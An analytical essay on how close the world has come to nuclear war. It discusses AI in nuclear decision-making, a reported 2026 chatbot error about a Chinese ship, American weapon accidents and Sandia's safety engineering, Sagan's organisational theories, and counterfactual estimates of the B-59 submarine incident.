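Software could help catch false alarms. A simple error check would have caught the faulty chip of 1980, and a program that accounted for the position of the sun might have caught the false missiles of 1983. Software also doesn't get tired. But it is hard to train it to recognise an attack that has never happened. Chatham House identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely for nuclear decisions. In 1983, a computer had already rated the detection as reliable when Petrov found his best reason to doubt it, which came from outside the sensor data. He asked why anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

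In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, the psychologist Paul Slovic, who led the 2024 survey on nuclear use, and the security scholar Herbert Lin (2026) warn that current AI systems could amplify the blind spots in human judgement, speed up escalation and overload leaders with information during a crisis. The 1979 false alarm, which took six minutes to disprove, gives some support to their concern about speed. A system that saves time is useful only if officers spend that time checking the alarm.

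AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, by contrast, presents it as "good news" that AI will not start a nuclear war anytime soon. It also says the fear that it will has spread to the United Nations, the US Congress and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which cited AI when it moved its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026. The clock stood at 12 minutes in the aftermath of the Cuban missile crisis. Because the clock reflects its keepers' judgement rather than a measurement, the comparison is poor evidence that the world is now in more danger.

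The disagreement is narrower than the two titles suggest, because Slovic and Lin also describe wars that people start. It is mainly about whether to blame AI when a person acts on its mistake.

Simulations have not settled the matter. Kenneth Payne of King's College London had AI models play against each other in imaginary nuclear crises. His game sometimes accidentally made a player's move more aggressive than the player had chosen, and only that player knew it was an accident, as can happen in a real crisis. But a LessWrong post, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that these accidents could only escalate the conflict and began only once the game had reached nuclear levels. Part of the escalation therefore came from the rules. Real accidents sometimes prevent escalation, as the blocked stairway on the submarine B-59 may have done.

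Despite the American commitment to human control, Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists told Politico, as relayed by Futurism, that he could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether and how AI should be used in nuclear command and communications. Other experts worry that rivalry with Russia and China will weaken the commitment, or that officials will enter a nuclear war by mistake because a flawed system indicates that war is unavoidable. A human who makes the final decision from a false summary would be misinformed, as Brzezinski was before his third telephone call.

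AI could also weaken the protection that separate sensors give. If one model summarises the satellite data, radar data and intelligence reports, one error by the model may affect all three summaries. The leader would then see three sources agree, as officers saw three command posts agree in 1979.

### The Chinese ship

A recent episode shows how this might happen, though the public evidence for it is thin. According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, CNN, September 2026), an intelligence report circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military prepared to act.

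The report was false. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot to assess information about the ship's manifest, and the chatbot combined secret signals intelligence with public material and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, according to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*. The format probably made the error more convincing, as the ordinary warning screens had done for the test data in 1979.

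CNN relied on anonymous sources, and not all of them confirmed every detail. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. The Pentagon did not respond to its questions.

The most dramatic claim, that the report "almost started a war", is one person's opinion about what would have followed. Israel National News attributes it to the same person who called the report "entirely false", while The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes the two remarks to different people.

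Biddle (2026) goes further in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, an article for The Intercept that relies on CNN's report for its facts, and writes that the incident could have led to human extinction. The published accounts give no sign that either country put nuclear forces on alert. For a nuclear war to follow, the Americans would have had to board the ship, the boarding turn violent, China retaliate, and the fighting grow until one government chose to use nuclear weapons. The two governments would have had days or weeks to stop, and an American apology for a mistaken search would have been an obvious first step. If CNN's sources are right, the episode can reasonably be called a near miss for an armed clash between two nuclear powers. It was much further from nuclear war than the events on B-59 or the U-2 flight over Siberia in 1962.

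Politicians have taken the report seriously but have not confirmed it. Senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked for inspectors general to investigate the reported ship incident and a strike in Iran in which an AI targeting platform had reportedly used outdated maps. According to Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures*, the material they released does not independently establish either failure. House Democrats Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia wrote to President Trump that the ship incident "could have easily precipitated a war with China", according to FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*, but their letter is not separate evidence that it happened.

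Toyo Keizai's *米中AI覇権競争には軍事衝突のリスクが潜んでいた* credits the people involved with the outcome. In its account, officials were still looking for corroboration when they discovered the error, minutes before the operation was due to begin. If their procedures required that search, the safeguards worked as designed, as they had at NORAD. But the military had sent up aircraft before the search was finished, and some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting pressure on analysts to produce and share reports faster.

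## Did engineered safeguards prevent an accidental nuclear explosion?

Weapon accidents are a good place to look for evidence of design. A false alarm can start a war only if someone believes it and gives an order, but a bomb in a burning aircraft might explode without any human decision. Whether it does depends on how engineers built it and on chance.

American forces had at least 700 significant accidents and incidents involving 1,250 nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968, according to a government record cited in the Los Angeles Times article *H-bomb nearly detonated on East Coast in 1961, author writes* (2013). Many were minor, such as a warhead that fell four feet from a truck. In others, bombers crashed or burned with hydrogen bombs aboard, but no accident caused a nuclear explosion.

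### Always and never

A nuclear-armed state wants its weapons always to explode when ordered and never to explode otherwise. The journalist Eric Schlosser made this always/never dilemma a theme of *Command and Control* (2013), his history of American nuclear accidents. Engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the electrical and safety systems of American weapons, also use the words "always" and "never". Brewer equates "always" with reliability and "never" with safety in *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process*.

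Suppose a safety switch closes by mistake in one accident in a thousand, and sticks open on one real order in a thousand. Adding a second, independent switch to the circuit cuts the chance of an accidental firing to one in a million, because both would have to close by mistake. But it roughly doubles the chance of a dud, to two in a thousand, because either can stick open.

Officers stressed that nuclear weapons must always work when needed, because deterrence depended on it and a Soviet attack could arrive within half an hour. In February 1959 General Thomas Power, who commanded the American bomber force, wrote that safety had to be balanced against reliability and "quick reaction time". The National Security Archive's *New Details on the 1961 Goldsboro Nuclear Accident* (2014) presents his letter alongside a Sandia study from the same month. According to the study, weapons kept ready for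 war could not be absolutely safe, and safety was "fundamentally a matter of playing percentages". The study also warned that an adversary or ally might mistake an accidental explosion for the start of a nuclear war.

In *Accidents and the bomb*, Wellerstein (2014) explains that Sandia's engineers knew how a circuit could misbehave in a fire, while Air Force commanders saw only the reassuring final data. After a while, the Air Force no longer told Sandia about all of its accidents. Sandia's engineers did not help their case when they once described a new safety device to the military as a "goofproofer", and Air Force officers replied that they had no goof-offs.

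### When the core moved inside the bomb

The first American bombs had a simple safeguard. Crews kept the core of plutonium or uranium apart from the rest of the bomb and inserted it only when they might need to use the bomb. A bomb without its core could not produce a nuclear explosion, even if it burned, hit the ground or its conventional explosive went off. Crawford (2023) writes that the military stored the cores behind a bank-vault door, with mechanical locks that enforced a two-person rule.

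In the late 1950s the United States introduced sealed weapons, which had the core built in. They were quicker to use, but an accident now involved a complete bomb. In August 1958 a briefing officer told President Eisenhower that the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion "approaches zero".

Some of this confidence came from one-point safety. A nuclear bomb works by implosion, in which a shell of conventional explosive squeezes the core from all sides at once. If a crash sets off the explosive at one point, the uneven pressure should scatter the core without a significant nuclear explosion. Designers can build this protection into the shape of the bomb, so it needs no switch.

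One-point safety does not protect against an electrical fault. If a fire melts the solder on a circuit board and connects a battery to the firing circuit, the bomb may detonate its explosive exactly as designed. Wellerstein reports that Sandia's engineers found this quite plausible in some of the older weapons.

### Goldsboro

Just after midnight on 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and its two hydrogen bombs fell out. Three of the eight crew members died. Each bomb had a yield of about four megatons, roughly 260 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

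As the aircraft twisted apart, it pulled out the first bomb's safety pins, which the crew could have removed by pulling a cord in the cockpit. The bomb then behaved as though the crew had dropped it on a target. Its generator supplied power, its pressure switches registered the fall, its parachute opened, and its timer and batteries started. When the bomb hit the ground, a crush switch sent the signal to fire. The bomb did not explode because the arm/safe switch, which the crew controlled from the cockpit, was still set to "safe".

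The second bomb's parachute did not open, so its timer never started the high-voltage battery, and the bomb broke up on impact. The shock turned the indicator on its arm/safe switch to "armed" but also damaged the contacts the switch needed to work. The National Security Archive at first said this bomb came closer to detonating than the other, and later corrected this.

In 1969 Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, reviewed the accident in a memo headed "How I learned to mistrust the H-Bomb". The physicist Ralph Lapp had written that five of six safety devices failed, and Arms Control Wonk repeated that count fifty years later. Jones counted four. One was not effective in the air, the breakup of the aircraft defeated two, and the fourth, the arm/safe switch, held. He wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe, and thought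 a short circuit during the breakup could credibly have armed the bomb.

### Was it really one switch?

Schlosser obtained the memo, and *The Guardian* published it in 2013, prompting alarming headlines and some sceptical replies. Breaking Defense (2013) presented the accident as an example of how well the military had balanced the risks. The weapons historian Maggelet (2013), in *Goldsboro 19 steps away from detonation*, had already argued that neither bomb came close to a nuclear explosion. He points out that the crew had to complete at least 19 checklist steps before dropping an armed bomb. Two crew members, sitting apart, had to supply power before the arm/safe switch could turn, and the bomb's own batteries could not turn it. He also says two other safety switches in the first bomb held.

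Maggelet is right about the second bomb, but his case is weaker for the first. Two Sandia reports from 1961, which the National Security Archive (2022) published in fuller form, and a 1987 Sandia review all credit the arm/safe switch with preventing the explosion. Sandia's engineers had examined the wreckage and had no obvious motive to make their own weapons look worse. The 19 steps are also less reassuring than they sound, because the crash itself completed several of them.

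The reliability of the switch is also disputed. *The final switch* (Wellerstein, 2013) describes an internal Sandia film in which engineers say that switches of this type had operated by accident in some thirty other incidents. Maggelet replies that the causes were damaged connector pins, crew mistakes and faulty control equipment, and that none of those weapons was ready to fire. But those weapons had not gone through the other steps of a bomb drop. At Goldsboro the fall had completed those steps, so an accidental turn of the switch might have been enough to set off the bomb.

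The thirty incidents in which such switches turned are not enough to calculate the odds of it happening at Goldsboro, because nobody knows how often the switches went through similar trouble without turning. A stray current would also have had to reach the switch before the bomb separated from the aircraft's wiring. The chance of an explosion may therefore have been fairly small. Goldsboro was still a near miss, because one more fault, of a kind that had happened before, could have led to a four-megaton explosion. Robert McNamara told American officials in 1963 that the country had avoided one "by the slightest margin of chance".

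The switch worked as its makers intended, so design deserves credit. But a single event defeated two of the other safeguards, so the safeguards were not all independent of each other. The cords that pulled out the pins were a known problem. General Power had wanted to replace them because he thought another arrangement would work better in combat, and a programme to remove them had begun before the crash. The change would have improved both readiness and safety, but it came too late to prevent the cords from pulling out the pins in this crash.

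### Palomares and Thule

In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over the Spanish village of Palomares, killing seven airmen. Three hydrogen bombs fell on land and one fell into the sea. The conventional explosive in at least two of them went off and scattered plutonium over the village. Two years later, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The conventional explosive in all four of its bombs went off and spread plutonium across the ice.

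These two accidents are the best evidence that one-point safety worked. The explosive in at least six bombs detonated in uncontrolled conditions without causing a nuclear explosion. This shows that the protection was real, though six bombs are too few to prove that the risk was tiny.

Both bombers were flying on airborne alert, a programme that kept armed aircraft in the air around the clock so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all. The Pentagon ended these flights only after Thule, seven years after Goldsboro (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). In 1990, a congressional panel found that no accident since Thule had scattered plutonium from an American weapon.

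### One in a billion

In the spring of 1968, shortly after the Thule crash, Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee on nuclear weapons, set numerical safety goals for new weapons. The chance of a premature nuclear explosion was to be no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and no more than one in a million for each warhead exposed to an accident such as a fire or crash. He also defined a weapon as one-point safe if setting off its conventional explosive at any one point had no more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT.

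The National Security Archive states the main goal differently, as a one-in-a-million risk per year for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons. The two versions are equivalent if a weapon lasts about ten years and one warhead a year suffers a serious accident.

Nobody could confirm such figures by waiting for accidents. If something has not failed in *n* independent trials, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence. Confirming a risk of one in a million would take about three million accidents without a nuclear explosion. The 1,250 weapons involved in incidents up to 1968 show only that the risk was below about one in 400. Even that overstates the evidence for safety, because many of the incidents were minor and some of the early bombs had no core.

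Engineers instead tried to reach the goal by combining safeguards whose individual risks of failure they could test, then multiplying those risks together. In 1972 Sandia developed a system in which a barrier shields the bomb's firing parts from stray electricity. Power can get through only via two strong links, switches that should stay open in a crash or fire. One closes when it receives a coded signal that a human operator initiates and a short circuit is very unlikely to imitate. The other closes when the weapon moves as it would in real use, for example by accelerating like a missile.

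The system also has a weak link, a part that the bomb needs to explode but that fails early in a fire. The bomb should therefore stop working before the fire is hot enough to defeat the strong links. *Evolution of the Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Design Safety Principles*, a Sandia tutorial, lists the underlying principles as isolation, incompatibility and inoperability.

Two strong links that each fail in one accident in a thousand would together meet the goal of one in a million, provided their failures are unrelated. Tests can support the one-in-a-thousand figure for each link, but a single cause could still disable both, just as a shared fault could make separate warning systems give the same false alarm. If an unforeseen kind of fire disabled both links in one accident in 100,000, the total risk would be about eleven times the goal.

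The 1990 congressional panel endorsed the design but wrote that it was "physically impossible" to confirm figures like one in a million for every contingency. William Stevens, who led Sandia's weapon safety work for many years, wrote that the risks "cannot be zero and cannot ever be really known". The figures were useful mainly as targets. To meet them, engineers had to add independent barriers and look for ways that one accident could defeat every barrier.

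### How long the improvements waited

The first bombs with strong and weak links entered service in 1977, but thousands of older weapons lacked them. In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, asked the government to modify or retire seven types of weapon carried by aircraft. Stevens recalled that officials responded with "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's engineers then toured Washington with a board of bomb parts they had burned and crushed in tests, and some defence officials were furious.

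The officials had reasons to delay modifying old weapons. The work would take money from newer and safer ones, and many of the old weapons were due to retire anyway. But a review in the mid-1970s had found that Sandia could not calculate how unsafe the existing weapons were in some accidents. Senior officials decided that gradual improvement was acceptable because no accidental nuclear explosion had occurred, although luck could have produced the same record.

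Two accidents in one week of September 1980 showed the danger of waiting. On 15 September, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota, but a strong wind kept the flames away from the weapons. Roger Batzel, director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, later told senators that the result could have been worse in one respect than Chernobyl, referring to plutonium contamination rather than a nuclear explosion.

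Three days later, a worker servicing a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which fell about 80 feet and punctured a fuel tank. The missile exploded early the next morning, killing one man and injuring 21. The blast blew off the silo's 740-ton door and threw out the nine-megaton warhead, which landed near the entrance to the site. There was no nuclear explosion, and the warhead's conventional explosives did not detonate either. Sandia had already listed a closely related bomb, the B53, among four weapons that needed urgent attention.

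The wind direction at Grand Forks was plainly luck. The warhead's safety features seem to have worked at Damascus, but by then Sandia's own engineers no longer trusted that generation of weapons to stay safe in every kind of accident.

### The Drell panel

In 1990, Congress asked three physicists, Sidney Drell, John Foster and Charles Townes, to review the arsenal. Their report for the House Armed Services Committee, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), praised the military's care and noted that no accident had ever produced a nuclear yield. But only about half of the weapons had the modern system of strong and weak links. An earlier government review had called it "distressing" that officials identified ways in 1973 to make the stockpile safer but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984.

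The panel was most concerned about a short-range missile called the SRAM-A, which bombers carried on alert. Experts had warned since 1974 that a fire could scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. The government took it off alert bombers only in June 1990, after the danger became public. New three-dimensional computer models had also shown that, for some warheads, the risk of an unintended nuclear explosion was greater than designers at the weapons laboratories had believed.

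Only a quarter of the arsenal used insensitive high explosive, which is very hard to set off by accident and could have greatly reduced the contamination at Palomares and Thule. It has about two-thirds of the energy of ordinary explosive, so a warhead needs more of it. In 1983 the Navy chose ordinary explosive for the W88 warhead on its Trident II missile, and the W88 still uses it. The safer explosive would have meant a somewhat smaller yield, about 10 per cent less range, or seven warheads on each missile instead of eight. Dick Cheney, then secretary of defence, defended the W88 as safe when properly deployed (Los Angeles Times, 1990).

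The panel warned that a system's record did not justify complacency, however "successful—and lucky" the system had been. Safety then improved quickly, partly because the Cold War was ending. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the bombers off alert and retired many of the older weapons.

### Locks against people

Unlike strong links, which guard against accidents, coded locks called permissive action links protect against people who might arm a weapon without authority. The United States developed these locks around 1960, first for weapons stationed overseas, where an ally's soldiers might seize a weapon or an officer might act alone.

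The locks on Minuteman missiles were useful only if the launch code was secret. In 2004 Bruce Blair, who had served as a Minuteman missile officer in the early 1970s, wrote that the Air Force had set the code to eight zeros and left it there until 1977. He said the crews' checklist included making sure the dials still read zero. McNamara, who had ordered the locks as secretary of defence, told Blair he was shocked and outraged.

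The Air Force later told Congress that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman. That statement could be true even if the dials stood at zero, because nobody has ever launched a Minuteman in war. Blair had worked with the equipment, so his account deserves weight, but no public document confirms or refutes it. Even if he was right, a launch still required several officers in separate control centres to act together. The zeros would have removed the protection against a group of officers conspiring to launch, but would not have made an accidental explosion more likely.

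### Sagan's test

Two theories of organisations make different predictions about systems like this one. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the first, normal accident theory, in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that small faults in a complex system combine in ways nobody foresaw, and that if the parts are tightly linked, the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. In his view, such a system will eventually have a serious accident whatever safeguards people add, and extra safeguards may increase the danger by adding complexity.

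High reliability theorists are more hopeful. Todd La Porte and his colleagues at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people do dangerous work every day with very few disasters. They and others found that organisations can operate this safely if leaders put safety first, build in backups, train constantly and learn from errors.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear forces. These forces seemed a hard case for Perrow because they were disciplined and well funded and had never caused an accidental nuclear explosion or war. Sagan thought the absence of such a disaster could not settle the question, so he searched the archives for near misses. High reliability theory predicted that he would find few serious ones and that the military had quickly fixed their causes, while Perrow's theory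 predicted many, some of them caused by the safeguards themselves.

Sagan found many failures, including command errors during the Cuban missile crisis and the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. His most striking example of a backup that added danger was the bomber that crashed near Thule. Its crew had been monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if commanders lost contact with the radar, the crew could tell them whether the Soviet Union had attacked it. But if the bomber had crashed closer to the base and one of its bombs had exploded, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the bomber, just as they would in a real attack.

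Sagan also found that the military learned slowly. Officers could expect blame for accidents, so they had reasons to play them down, and secrecy kept the details from people who could have learned from them. He concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better, although he had expected the opposite.

Sandia's history supports much of this. The Air Force stopped reporting all of its accidents to the engineers, and known improvements were delayed for years. Organisational failures also continued after the weapons became safer. In 2007 an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours.

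One obvious objection to Perrow's theory is that the serious accident it predicts never happened. The Livermore physicist Ray Kidder, in *Assessment of the Safety of US Nuclear Weapons*, called the nuclear safety record of American weapons "perfect". The theory gives no date for the accident, so no number of safe years could refute it. High reliability theorists can also count a near miss as a success, because something prevented the accident. La Porte objected that his group had only described how some organisations achieve safety and had never claimed that good organisation guarantees it.

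These criticisms of the test are fair, since neither theory specifies how many near misses would count against it. But Sagan's evidence doesn't depend on Perrow being right about everything. The nuclear forces lacked some of the qualities that high reliability theory requires, especially open reporting and quick learning, so the theory gives little reason to credit good organisation for the absence of an accidental nuclear explosion.

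### How much belongs to engineering?

Engineering deserves more credit in some periods than in others. Until the late 1950s, storing the core separately made a nuclear explosion impossible in many accidents. From then until 1968, the most dangerous period, bombers regularly flew with sealed weapons that had no strong or weak links. One-point safety protected those weapons against impact, but protection against an electrical fault depended on switches that sometimes turned by accident. Luck probably contributed most in those years, though nobody can say how much, because Sandia never managed to calculate how unsafe the weapons were.

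The largest improvement after Thule was probably the decision to stop the airborne alert flights, because it left fewer bombs in the air, where they could fall or crash. That decision was deliberate, so it counts as design, but it changed how the military used the weapons rather than how they were built. Strong and weak links became common only in the 1980s, when crashes with nuclear weapons aboard had already become rare. They therefore explain little of the earlier safety record, but they are a good reason to expect fewer close calls from the weapons that have them.

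Sandia's engineers learned from accidents in which no nuclear explosion occurred. Their defenders could argue that safety always improves after accidents, as it did in civil aviation, but engineers there learned from crashes that killed people. Sandia's engineers deserve credit for taking the warnings seriously when many officials did not. They also needed the older safeguards to keep working until they finished the new ones.

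Nearly all of this evidence is American. The Soviet Union also had tens of thousands of weapons, and much less is known about their accidents and safety features. McNamara thought in 1963 that the Soviet Union was probably spending less than the United States to prevent accidents. If he was right, American engineering cannot explain why the Soviet Union also had no accidental nuclear explosion.

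## How can anyone judge how near a war that never happened was?

Crediting a safety switch with preventing a nuclear explosion at Goldsboro in 1961 implies that the bomb would have exploded if the switch had failed, and calling the outcome lucky implies that the switch could easily have failed. Explanations based on deterrence, treaties or the nuclear taboo similarly imply that war would have been more likely without the cause they name, but nobody can observe a history in which that cause was missing.

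Lebow (2000) argues in *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* that counterfactual claims differ from ordinary historical ones only in degree. Historians seldom have a document that proves why someone acted, so they infer the reason, and a counterfactual can rest on equally good evidence. After the arrest of Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, the agency asked a team of experts which procedures would have caught him sooner. The team knew his habits and his handlers' methods, so they could answer with some precision. Engineers who burn bomb parts to see whether a switch closes are in a similar position.

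Near misses are easier to judge than the overall effect of nuclear weapons because judging them requires imagining only small changes to history, such as putting one officer on a different submarine. John Mueller's argument that peace would have lasted without the bomb requires what Lebow calls a miracle counterfactual, because removing the bomb means rewriting a century of science and politics. Mueller also considered the Cuban missile crisis as it actually happened, though Khrushchev would have had little reason to send missiles to Cuba without nuclear warheads.

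A person can also deserve credit for ending a danger that something else would have ended anyway. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, points out that an outcome may still occur without one of its causes if another was enough to produce it. Stanislav Petrov's decision in 1983 may be such a case, since ground radars would probably have exposed the false alarm.

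### Six tests for a "what if"

In *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*, Tetlock and Belkin (1996) proposed six criteria for judging counterfactual arguments. Other scholars have mostly adopted these criteria with changes.

A clear counterfactual states exactly what changes and what is supposed to follow. Levy's example is the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. "No assassination" is too vague, because Austria might have reacted differently depending on whether the gunman missed, killed only the archduke's wife, or never attacked. Claims that an incident "nearly caused nuclear war" are often just as vague about the outcome, which could be one explosion at sea or the destruction of both countries.

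The assumptions must also be compatible with each other. Suppose someone argues that if Richard Nixon had won the 1960 election, which he narrowly lost, he would have bombed the missile sites in Cuba because he was more hawkish than Kennedy. Lebow replies that the same hawkishness would probably have led Nixon to rescue the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961. If the invasion had then overthrown Fidel Castro, Khrushchev would have had no communist Cuba to arm.

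An imagined change to history should be as small as possible. Franz Ferdinand's car stopped in front of the gunman because the procession had taken a wrong turn, so only a small change is needed to imagine him surviving. Levy adds that the best changes are those that seemed more likely beforehand than what actually happened. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, Virmajoki (2020) objects that even a far-fetched change can reveal a cause, but accepts that small changes are the right ones for showing that events could easily have gone differently, which is what a claim of luck has to show.

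The reasoning that connects the change to its result should fit well-established theories and statistics. Both are scarce for nuclear war. Lebow thinks international relations has no generally accepted theories, and Tetlock and Belkin themselves worried that each school of thought could produce its own supporting counterfactuals. According to Lebow's *Counterfactuals, History and Fiction* (2009), some scholars of deterrence did this when they counted the crises over Berlin and Taiwan as successes for deterrence, because they assumed that the Soviet Union or China would otherwise have attacked. Statistics are even scarcer. Only one country has suffered a nuclear attack, and it had no nuclear weapons, so there is no record of how a nuclear-armed government behaves after one.

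Finally, the reasoning should have testable implications for real events. For instance, if officers are more likely to believe a false alarm during a crisis, they should also make that mistake more often in exercises that begin with a crisis.

Hardly any claim about a nuclear near miss could pass all six tests. Lebow thinks it is unrealistic to require established laws in history and puts more weight on whether an argument is clear, complete and consistent. Levy still requires evidence but accepts more kinds, including records of what leaders intended to do in various situations. His version suits nuclear cases better because war plans and standing orders sometimes survive and show what officers were supposed to do next.

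### Events that put history back on course

Even if a small change had produced the expected result, later events might have undone it. Lebow calls such events second-order counterfactuals. His example comes from the historians Colin Martin and Geoffrey Parker, who think better weather or better decisions could have let the Spanish Armada land an army in England in 1588. Spain would then almost certainly have conquered the country. But its empire was already overextended and its next king was much less capable, so Martin and Parker believe England would have freed itself fairly soon.

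A nuclear explosion in 1962 might have frightened both governments into a settlement before it led to a general war. Considering what might have happened next can also make a near miss look worse, because if two countries are close enough to war, an officer who stops one accident may only have postponed the war. In 1965 a Vietcong attack on an American base at Pleiku helped lead to American escalation in Vietnam. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, remarked that "Pleikus are like streetcars", meaning that another would soon come along.

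### Why peace looks inevitable and war looks likely

People who know how events turned out tend to think the outcome was likely all along, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Lebow imagines how historians would have written about a war over Cuba in 1962. They would have traced it back through the arms race and the division of Europe to the Russian Revolution, and blamed two insecure leaders for mishandling the final crisis. Hardly anyone would have believed the Cold War could have ended peacefully. Historians can explain the peaceful ending just as easily, which is a reason to distrust explanations that come easily for either outcome.

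*Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), by Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, examined how experts think about such alternatives. The experts with the most faith in general theories, such as nuclear deterrence, were the most dismissive of the idea that a small change could have altered history. They were also the most likely to argue that later events would have put it back on course. But people who see the world as orderly accept near misses when these help excuse a failed theory. For example, an expert who wrongly predicted a war can say that it almost happened.

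In one experiment, foreign policy experts judged when some peaceful ending to the Cuban missile crisis had become inevitable, and when every more violent ending had become impossible. The two answers should match, because peace is certain once violence is impossible. But the experts saw a substantially greater chance of a violent ending when asked about violent endings than when asked about peaceful ones.

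Some experts also judged six narrower kinds of violent ending separately, which differed, for example, in whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The probabilities they gave added up to much more than the probability experts gave when they judged all the violent endings as a group. With the probability of a peaceful ending included, the total came to well over 100 per cent, which is impossible.

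An expert might first give peace a 70 per cent chance and war 30 per cent. If she then considers six kinds of war one at a time, she might give each 10 per cent, because each is easy to picture and 10 per cent seems low. The wars would then add up to 60 per cent, and the total including peace would be 130 per cent.

Lebow recommended this kind of exercise as a remedy for hindsight, since imagining other outcomes reminds people that they were once unsure. In an earlier experiment he cites, people who read stories about what might happen to patients after therapy rated those futures as more likely, even after learning that the stories were hypothetical. The remedy therefore relies partly on another bias, and nothing in the method shows when people have overcorrected. Tetlock reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that open-minded experts were especially prone to give too much probability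 to too many scenarios.

The experiments measured opinions, so they cannot show how likely war was in 1962. But they give good reason to think that someone who knows only that peace held will probably underestimate the danger, and that someone who has just read about fainting sailors and a shouting submarine captain will probably overestimate it. A sensible precaution is to describe the peaceful endings in as much detail as the violent ones, and then make their probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

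### B-59, step by step

Judgments of how near a war was depend heavily on assumptions, as the case of the Soviet submarine B-59 shows. On 27 October 1962 its captain, Valentin Savitsky, probably ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and Vasily Arkhipov may have helped stop him.

The smallest useful change is to put Arkhipov on one of the other three submarines. If he was equally likely to sail on any of the four, there was a 75 per cent chance that he would not be on B-59. By Levy's standard this is an excellent starting point, because his absence was more likely than his presence. The outcome to judge is a general nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union within about a week.

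The table breaks the path to that war into six steps. The percentages are invented to show the method.

| Step | Each step judged in isolation | Each disaster makes the next likelier | Fear makes leaders stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savitsky orders the torpedo prepared | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Without Arkhipov there, he fires it | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| It explodes and destroys an American warship | 80% | 80% | 80% |
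| Kennedy attacks Cuba | 30% | 70% | 20% |
| Soviet troops in Cuba use nuclear weapons | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| General nuclear war follows | 30% | 60% | 20% |
| **All six steps happen** | **0.2%** | **2.4%** | **0.04%** |

Multiplying the percentages gives the right answer only if each one assumes that all the earlier steps have happened. The percentage for an American attack on Cuba, for example, should be how likely Kennedy was to attack after a nuclear torpedo had killed hundreds of American sailors, not how likely he was to attack that week overall.

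Treating the steps as dependent can raise or lower the chance of general war, because the loss of the warship might provoke both sides or frighten them into a ceasefire. General war is more than fifty times as likely under the second set of percentages as under the third, although the two sets differ only in how people react after the torpedo explodes.

The chance of a nuclear attack at sea is about 11 per cent in all three versions. Someone could therefore be fairly confident that B-59 came close to using a nuclear weapon and still have very little idea how close it came to starting a general war.

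The six tests narrow the choice a little. The compatibility test counts against assuming that Kennedy would have given in to his military chiefs, because he resisted them the same day, after a Soviet crew shot down a U-2. But losing a warship to a nuclear weapon would have been a much greater provocation, so his restraint over the U-2 is not conclusive. Theory is also inconclusive, because Thomas Schelling's description of the brink as a slippery slope suggests that each disaster makes the next likelier, while Pauly and McDermott's description of it as having ledges suggests that a leader could still stop.

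There are no statistics for the last three steps, but there is a little evidence about whether a captain would fire. The US Navy also hunted the submarines B-130 and B-36 until they surfaced, and neither fired its nuclear torpedo. This is only weak evidence that captains would hold back, because if each of the three had had a one-in-three chance of firing, there would still have been about a 30 per cent chance that none of them did.

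Long chains of events are nearly always improbable. Lebow illustrates this with a playful argument that neither world war would have happened if Mozart had lived to 65. Even if each of five steps had a 50 per cent chance, the whole chain would have only a 3 per cent chance. But he warns that this does not make what happened inevitable, because events could have gone differently in many other ways. Likewise, a torpedo could have led to general war without an attack on Cuba, for example if Khrushchev had expected an American strike and fired first.

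An estimate should include such alternative routes, but adding them one by one invites the error that Tetlock and Lebow found. To avoid it, an estimator should make the probabilities of everything that could have followed the sinking of the warship add up to 100 per cent. In the most dangerous version above, this path to general war has a probability of 21 per cent (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6), which leaves 79 per cent for a ceasefire, a fight at sea, a war confined to Cuba and any other route to general war. Anyone who thinks a ceasefire alone had an 85 per cent chance must lower the 21 per cent to 15 per cent or less.

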